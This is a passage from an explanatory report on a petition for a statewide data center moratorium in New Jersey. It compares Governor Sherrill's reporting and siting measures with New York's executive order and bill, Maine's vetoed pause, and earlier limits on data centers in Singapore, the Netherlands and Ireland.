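Sherrill may once have favored tighter controls. *Data centers must report water, energy use under new law* (Nieto-Munoz, 2026) says she had "pledged months ago to seek limits on data center construction." None of the four parts limits how many data centers companies can build, or where. Sherrill does not appear to have changed her position on a moratorium since the September interview.

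### Who supports her approach?

Business groups wanted even less regulation. Michele Siekerka, president of the New Jersey Business & Industry Association, opposed the July law, saying "a tariff on an emerging industry is not the answer," according to NJBIA's *Sherrill signs legislation tackling energy costs data center power demand*. Because the association objects to special electricity rates, it is unlikely to support a three-year halt. Developers have sued towns over local bans.

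Construction unions have an interest in getting projects built, especially now that the law guarantees good wages on them. Greg Lalevee of the Operating Engineers took a position on electricity rates that is much closer to Sherrill's plan than to a moratorium, although he was commenting on a poll, not the petition.

Environmental groups are divided. Anjuli Ramos, state director of the Sierra Club, called the reporting law "a significant step in the right direction." New Jersey Citizen Action, which had signed the coalition's letter, thanked Sherrill for "decisive action." New Jersey LCV also praised the law, but within a month it asked for more legislation on siting and water. These groups see the laws as progress, but not necessarily as enough.

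The petition's organizers think the laws do far too little. Dziobek told Hayes that the public wants more than "one-off bills" that don't address the whole problem. Amy Goldsmith, the state director of Clean Water Action, wants no permits issued until the state has adopted strict, enforceable rules, which is close to the open-ended pause in the coalition's letter. Tittel, the former Sierra Club director, wrote that what Sherrill calls guardrails are "really green lights," because companies can use as much water and power as before if they report it.

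Tittel is right about the reporting law, but his criticism is less fair to the plan as a whole. The July law makes large data centers bear financial risks that might otherwise have fallen on other customers, which may cause some speculative projects to be dropped.

### The diesel spill

In mid-September, diesel fuel from a data center spilled into a tributary of the Hackensack River in northern New Jersey. Sherrill alluded to the spill in the Politico interview. If corporations made all the decisions, she said, they would find it cheaper to dump pollution in a river than to treat it, and "that's where government comes in."

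None of the four parts of her plan would have directly prevented the spill. Data centers commonly store diesel for their backup generators. The reporting law requires owners to list those generators but does not regulate fuel tanks. The August guidance advises towns to look closely at fuel storage only when someone proposes a new center, mainly because of the fire risk.

The spill therefore tests the state's older environmental laws and how well the DEP enforces them. It is unclear whether the DEP has penalized the operator. The department was willing to act against the industry the following week, when it fined DataOne over its unpermitted generators, but that pollution had begun months earlier. A moratorium on new data centers would not make existing fuel tanks safer. More inspections could, but neither Sherrill's plan nor the petition provides for them.

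### The petition's three tasks

The petition lists three jobs for the state to do during the pause. Sherrill's measures cover parts of each.

| Task | What the state has done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Study combined energy demand | Reports from data centers; utilities must give PJM a total for expected data center demand | Partly met |
| Study combined water demand | Reports from data centers | Mostly unmet |
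| Set standards for energy sourcing | BPU rules due by July 2027, with incentives for clean energy | Partly met |
| Set standards for siting, noise and environmental protection | Voluntary guidance for towns | Unmet |
| Give communities a meaningful voice | Technical help and recommended hearings | Partly met |

The gap on water matters most in South Jersey. The state will soon know how much water each data center used in the past six months, but these measures don't require anyone to estimate the total that the proposed centers would draw from the same aquifer, or to decide what total would be too much.

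A pending bill, S4402, could fill much of the gap in standards. Senator Troy Singleton, a Democrat from Burlington County, introduced it in June, two weeks before the matching Assembly bill, A5294. Sherrill could support S4402 without accepting a moratorium, and doing so would answer her critics better than issuing more guidance.

The governor has offered a say mainly to the towns that would host data centers. She signed the reporting law in South Brunswick, a few miles from the site of a proposed data center. The mayor, Charlie Carley, said that her plan gives places like his "a real say in what comes next." Neighboring East Brunswick and North Brunswick had recently banned data centers. The guidance urges South Brunswick to coordinate with other affected governments, but its neighbors would have no vote on the project.

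## What have data center pauses done elsewhere?

Pauses elsewhere have often led to new rules, but those rules have usually kept tight limits on data centers. In Ireland, data centers' electricity use kept growing during the pause because developers could still use grid connections they had already secured. New York's statewide pause, the closest precedent for the petition, is less than five months old, which is too recent to show whether it has hurt the economy or produced better rules.

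### New York's order

Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed Executive Order No. 62 on July 14, 2026. The order requires New York's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), the counterpart of New Jersey's DEP, to put on hold certain permit applications for building or expanding data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. Buildings on the same or adjoining sites count together, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), so a developer can't avoid the order by splitting up a project.

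The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It also exempts applications the DEC declared complete before July 14. Towns can keep issuing their own permits, and the DEC can keep granting approvals that leave officials no discretion, such as registrations.

Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that Hochul's order has no fixed deadline. The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, finishes a statewide environmental impact study, so it will run longer if the study is late. This makes the order closer to the open-ended pause in the New Jersey coalition's letter than to the petition's fixed three years. Most coverage nevertheless calls it a one-year moratorium, and Hochul's press release, which Orleans Hub's *NY puts one-year moratorium on large-scale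 data centers* (2026) reprints, says the pause will last "up to one year."

Hochul acted through an agency she controls, as Governors Byrne and Kean did in New Jersey. She could also rely on the State Environmental Quality Review Act, which requires New York agencies to consider environmental effects before giving a project discretionary approval, even if the project is private. The statewide study falls under that law, so the state can defend the pause as time to finish a legally recognized kind of review. New Jersey has no general law of this kind for private projects, so Sherrill would have a harder time making the same argument.

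The order gives each piece of work to a named agency:

- The Department of Public Service must study energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, and hold a public hearing.
- The same department must set up a working group on grid connections within 60 days, and the group must report within 90 days of the order.
- The DEC has 12 months to report on whether data centers call for new rules on water withdrawals.
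- Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, has 60 days to publish guidance for towns that negotiate benefits with developers.

The department must also consider a fund that would make data centers pay toward grid improvements and new clean power. The New Jersey petition does not specify such assignments or deadlines.

One of New York's deadlines may already have slipped. The town guidance was due 60 days after the order, in mid-September, but *Recommendations for ESD's Community Investment Framework for Governor's Data Center Moratorium* (2026), by the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, gives the due date as November.

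### Why lawmakers want more

New York's Legislature had passed its own pause on June 4, as part of the Responsible Data Center Development Act. The Assembly voted 102 to 39, mostly along party lines, according to *Legislature moves ahead on plan to slow data centers* (Roy, 2026). Hochul neither signed nor vetoed the bill before issuing her order. Foley & Lardner reported that one of her staff called the bill complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act while talks with legislators continued.

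The table draws on Davis Polk, Roy and two other legal summaries: DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) and Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

| | Hochul's order | The Legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size covered by the pause | 50 MW or more | 20 MW or more |
| Length | Until the state finishes its study, expected to take up to a year | One year from signing |
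| What it stops | Discretionary DEC permits | Nearly all new DEC approvals, including registrations |
| Projects exempt because they are under way | Those whose DEC applications were complete before the order | Those that have started construction by the day the bill takes effect |
| Other requirements | Studies and guidance | New electric and water rates, at least one-third renewable energy, payments to host communities, labor standards |

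Legislators seem to care about the last row at least as much as the lower threshold. Assemblymember Anna Kelles, who sponsored several of the bills that went into the final one, said the order "begins an important process" but that signing the bill would put many of the protections into law. New York's legislators settled for a one-year moratorium, though French (2026), in *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules*, also reports that Kelles had first championed three years, the same length that the New Jersey petition requests.

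Though stricter in other ways, the bill would exempt a developer who had started building but still had an incomplete DEC application, while the order would block that developer from continuing. The petition leaves this case open, and New York's two measures show at least two reasonable ways to set the cutoff.

The bill's pause would last 12 months, but Roy reports that the DEC would have 18 months to hold hearings and recommend regulations. Developers could start getting permits again six months before the DEC finished its recommendations. A three-year pause like the petition's would allow more time for that work.

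Senator Kristen Gonzalez, the Senate sponsor of New York's data center moratorium bill, was still campaigning for it in November (*Gonzalez renews data center bill push*, 2026). She spoke at a rally on December 2, when the bill was on its way to Governor Hochul's desk (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, 2026). Once it arrives, Hochul has ten days to sign it, veto it, or sign it on the condition that legislators agree to amend it (Greenberg Traurig, *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium Bill, Awaits Governor's Approval*). Gonzalez had said during the Senate debate that she expected amendments. The law firm Hodgson Russ predicted a veto by the end of the year (*Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.*).

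If Hochul signed the bill unchanged in December, its pause would run until December 2027. By then, New York would have had some kind of pause for about 17 months.

### Has the order changed anything yet?

The largest known test of New York's order is a 500-megawatt data center that Stream Data Centers wants to build at the STAMP industrial park in the rural town of Alabama, in western New York. The project would cost $19 billion, and Stream is seeking $1.43 billion in sales tax exemptions. The day the order was issued, opponents allied with the nearby Tonawanda Seneca Nation said it had paused the project because the state Department of Environmental Conservation had not yet declared Stream's applications complete (Orleans Hub, *Allies of the Tonawanda Seneca respond to NY moratorium on data centers*, 2026).

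The project hasn't been canceled. The day before Hochul signed the order, Plug Power announced that it was still selling land at the park to Stream for $142 million, but that regulatory issues had pushed the closing deadline to March 31, 2027, according to WSHU's *Plug Power sells land to Stream Data Centers* (2026). The order can't have directly caused the delay, which came first. But the company evidently knew a moratorium was coming, because its chief executive criticized it in a video the day of the announcement, and the Legislature had passed its bill nearly six weeks earlier. In December, *New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive Project*, in the trade publication Compute Forecast, still described the project as a test of whether the restrictions could influence developments already moving through the system.

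It can also be hard to say what counts as new. Vulcan, a bitcoin mine on Seneca Lake formerly called Greenidge, wants to become a data center and has asked for another 200 megawatts from the grid. Misdary (2026) reported in *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* that the DEC would not say whether the pause applied and said it had received no new applications for the change of use. The order covers "construction or expansion," so a company that mostly replaces the computers in an existing building might argue that it is doing neither.

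Developers may also respond by building smaller data centers. Davis Polk advised clients to consider redesigning their projects to use less than 50 megawatts. Ten 49-megawatt centers would use almost as much power as the one at STAMP, and if they were far enough apart, the order would cover none of them. But Foley & Lardner warned that such projects could still be covered if Hochul and the Legislature agree on a 20-megawatt threshold.

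New York's building unions, which tried to block the Legislature's bill, predict a larger effect. They argue that a moratorium sends data centers elsewhere and that the lost jobs don't come back when it ends. This contradicts the New Jersey petition's claim that a pause would not stop growth. Five months of delayed paperwork is too little evidence to show who is right. A better test would be how many of the projects seeking power in New York remain after the pause. Their requests totaled nearly 12,000 megawatts in May 2026. Some of these projects would have disappeared anyway, because developers often request power in several places and build in one.

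### Maine's veto

Maine's Legislature passed a statewide pause in April 2026, before New York's did. The bill, L.D. 307, would have stopped the state and its towns from permitting data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 1, 2027. By February 1, 2027, a 13-member council would have reported on where and how to build them. That would have left nine months to turn the council's advice into rules before the pause ended, which is a more sensible order than the one in New York's bill.

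Maine Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the moratorium bill on April 24, objecting that it made no exception for a $550 million data center in Jay, a town whose paper mill closed in 2023. In her veto message, she still called a moratorium "appropriate" given what massive data centers had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states (Office of the Maine Governor, 2026).

The town of Jay had spent two years on the project. The developers planned to reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment, and they already had several permits. Governor Mills expected more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. The developers estimated up to 1,000 and 150, according to Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*. The town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had asked for an exemption.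 Mills wrote that she would have signed the bill if it had included one.

Nearly all the Democratic legislators had backed the bill, but that still left it well short of the two-thirds needed to override her veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Mills said she would set up a commission by executive order to do the council's work. She also signed a law that bars data centers from the state's business tax incentives, according to the Office of the Maine Governor's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*.

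Maine never had a pause, so it is weak evidence about what pauses do and better evidence about how to get one passed. A single project with strong local support was enough to defeat the bill, even though the state had only nine data centers and Governor Mills agreed with the bill's purpose. Adding an exemption for projects like the one in Jay to the New Jersey petition might win over officials such as Chris Pollak, the Jackson councilmember who thinks towns that want data centers should be free to approve them. But Governor Sherrill's objection to a moratorium is much broader than Mills's was.

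### How many states have passed one?

The petition's figure of at least 11 states with moratorium bills is out of date. By early June, 14 states besides New York were considering a pause, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count that Roy cited. New Jersey's six-month bill came later, in September.

None of these bills appears to have become law by early December. Maine's was vetoed, and New York's was still awaiting Hochul's decision. A governor ordered the only statewide pause in force, which helps the petitioners' case for going to Sherrill instead of the Legislature. No American state has yet completed a pause, so evidence on what happens afterward has to come from abroad.

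### Singapore

Singapore's government stopped releasing state land for data centers in 2019 and stopped new ones on other land because it was worried about electricity, land and its climate targets. Data centers used about 7 percent of the country's electricity in 2020. Over roughly five years, the government had approved 14 data centers on state industrial land, with a combined capacity of 768 megawatts.

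The government set no public end date for the pause. It lifted the pause in January 2022 and invited applications that July, but only for a small pilot. Applicants had to meet a strict efficiency standard, under which a building could use no more than 0.3 units of electricity for cooling and everything else for each unit that reached the computers. In July 2023 the government awarded a total of about 80 megawatts to four applicants. Developers had waited about four years from the start of the pause to these first new awards.

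Before the pause, Singapore had been approving roughly 150 megawatts a year on state industrial land alone, about twice the capacity of the whole pilot. The government replaced the pause with rationing, and in 2024 it promised at least 300 megawatts more.

Singapore's data center industry kept growing despite the pause. Projects that already had approval continued, including a 150-megawatt Facebook data center announced in 2018, and by 2024 the country had more than 1,400 megawatts of capacity. This growth mostly reflects decisions the government made before 2019, so it does not show that the pause was harmless.

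Much of the new building went across the border to Johor, in Malaysia. The research firm DC Byte estimated that capacity there grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to more than 1,300 in 2024, though the 2024 figure includes projects still under construction or only planned. Singapore's limits surely pushed some companies over the border, but Johor also had cheaper land and power, and the worldwide AI boom began in the same years. Most of Johor's growth came after Singapore had lifted the pause, so the rationing that followed may have mattered more than the pause.

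Singapore's economy shrank in 2020 and recovered in 2021, but the pandemic's effects hide any effect of the pause, so those figures can't be used to test the petition's claim about growth.

### The Netherlands

The Dutch halt was the narrowest of the three. On February 16, 2022, the national government barred towns from approving hyperscale data centers for nine months. It defined these as sites larger than 10 hectares (about 25 acres) with a grid connection of at least 70 megawatts. It exempted Eemshaven and Middenmeer, two areas in the north that already had such centers.

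The government used the pause to write a permanent rule that kept the size limits and the two exemptions. The pause therefore did what its designers intended, but very large data centers remained barred from most of the country. Smaller data centers could still open throughout the pause, so national capacity totals are a poor measure of its effect.

The halt probably didn't cause the best-known Dutch cancellation of this period, that of Meta's enormous data center in Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam. The town council approved the zoning in December 2021, two months before the halt. The Dutch Senate then pressed the government not to sell Meta the public land it needed, and Meta gave up the plan in July 2022. The same public anger led to both the halt and the cancellation.

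### Dublin

Ireland restricted new data centers without formally declaring a moratorium. In November 2021 its energy regulator told grid companies to judge each new data center by whether the local grid had room and whether the center could supply its own backup power and cut its use when electricity was short. Around Dublin, where most of the country's data centers are, the grid was already full. EirGrid, the national grid operator, indicated that new data centers there were unlikely to get connections before 2028.

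Electricity use went up anyway, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office:

| Year | Electricity used by data centers | Share of metered use nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.0 million megawatt-hours | 14% |
| 2022 | 5.3 million | 18% |
| 2023 | 6.3 million | 21% |
| 2024 | 7.0 million | 22% |

Data centers used about 75 percent more electricity in 2024 than in 2021. The limits stopped new connection agreements but did not cancel old ones, so the many data centers that had not used all the power they were entitled to could still increase their use. The increase might have been larger without the limits, but the national figures can't show by how much. Growth slowed from 31 percent in 2022 to 10 percent in 2024, which may be because the limits were starting to work or simply because companies were using up their old agreements.

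Some developers proposed to connect to the gas network and generate their own electricity. Others kept applying for sites in Dublin and were rejected. In August 2024, the local council refused Google permission for another data center there, partly because the grid lacked capacity.

The regulator issued a new policy in December 2025, four years after the first. New data centers must provide generation or batteries that can match their demand, and after a transition period they must cover 80 percent of their yearly electricity use with power from new renewable projects in Ireland. The New Jersey coalition wants similar requirements, but Ireland's took a year longer to write than the proposed three-year moratorium would last.

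### How much of this applies to New Jersey?

Singapore and Ireland each eased demand on their grids by limiting data centers, a benefit New Jersey would not get. When a company built in Johor instead of Singapore, Singapore's grid did not have to supply it, but a project that moved from New Jersey to Pennsylvania would still draw on PJM, the regional grid that serves both states. The foreign cases are more useful for judging the benefits to land, noise and water, because the place that pauses keeps those benefits.

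Agreements made before a pause may be less of a problem in New Jersey than in Dublin, because New Jersey has far fewer data centers and much less forecast growth. But Vineland's project alone would use about as much power as 30 average PSE&G data centers, and a pause that exempted it would not apply to the site that inspired much of the campaign. The state would need a list of projects that already have permits or power contracts to estimate what a pause would stop.

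Irish developers' interest in gas is a more direct warning for New Jersey, where DataOne has already chosen to generate most of its own power in Vineland. If the state paused only new grid connections, more developers might do the same, exposing neighbors to the emissions. A pause on air permits would prevent some of this, but perhaps not the use of fuel cells, which Bloom says are exempt from those permits.

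New Jersey could copy the Dutch approach fairly easily because it has few very large sites. A threshold of 50 or 70 megawatts would exempt the ordinary data centers that serve banks, hospitals and phone companies, so the cost to the wider economy would probably be low. The builders and towns behind the few large projects would bear most of it. The Dutch already had a rule in mind when they started, which may be why they needed only nine months to prepare it. New Jersey already has siting bills pending, S4402 and A5294, so it may need less than three years for everything except the water study.
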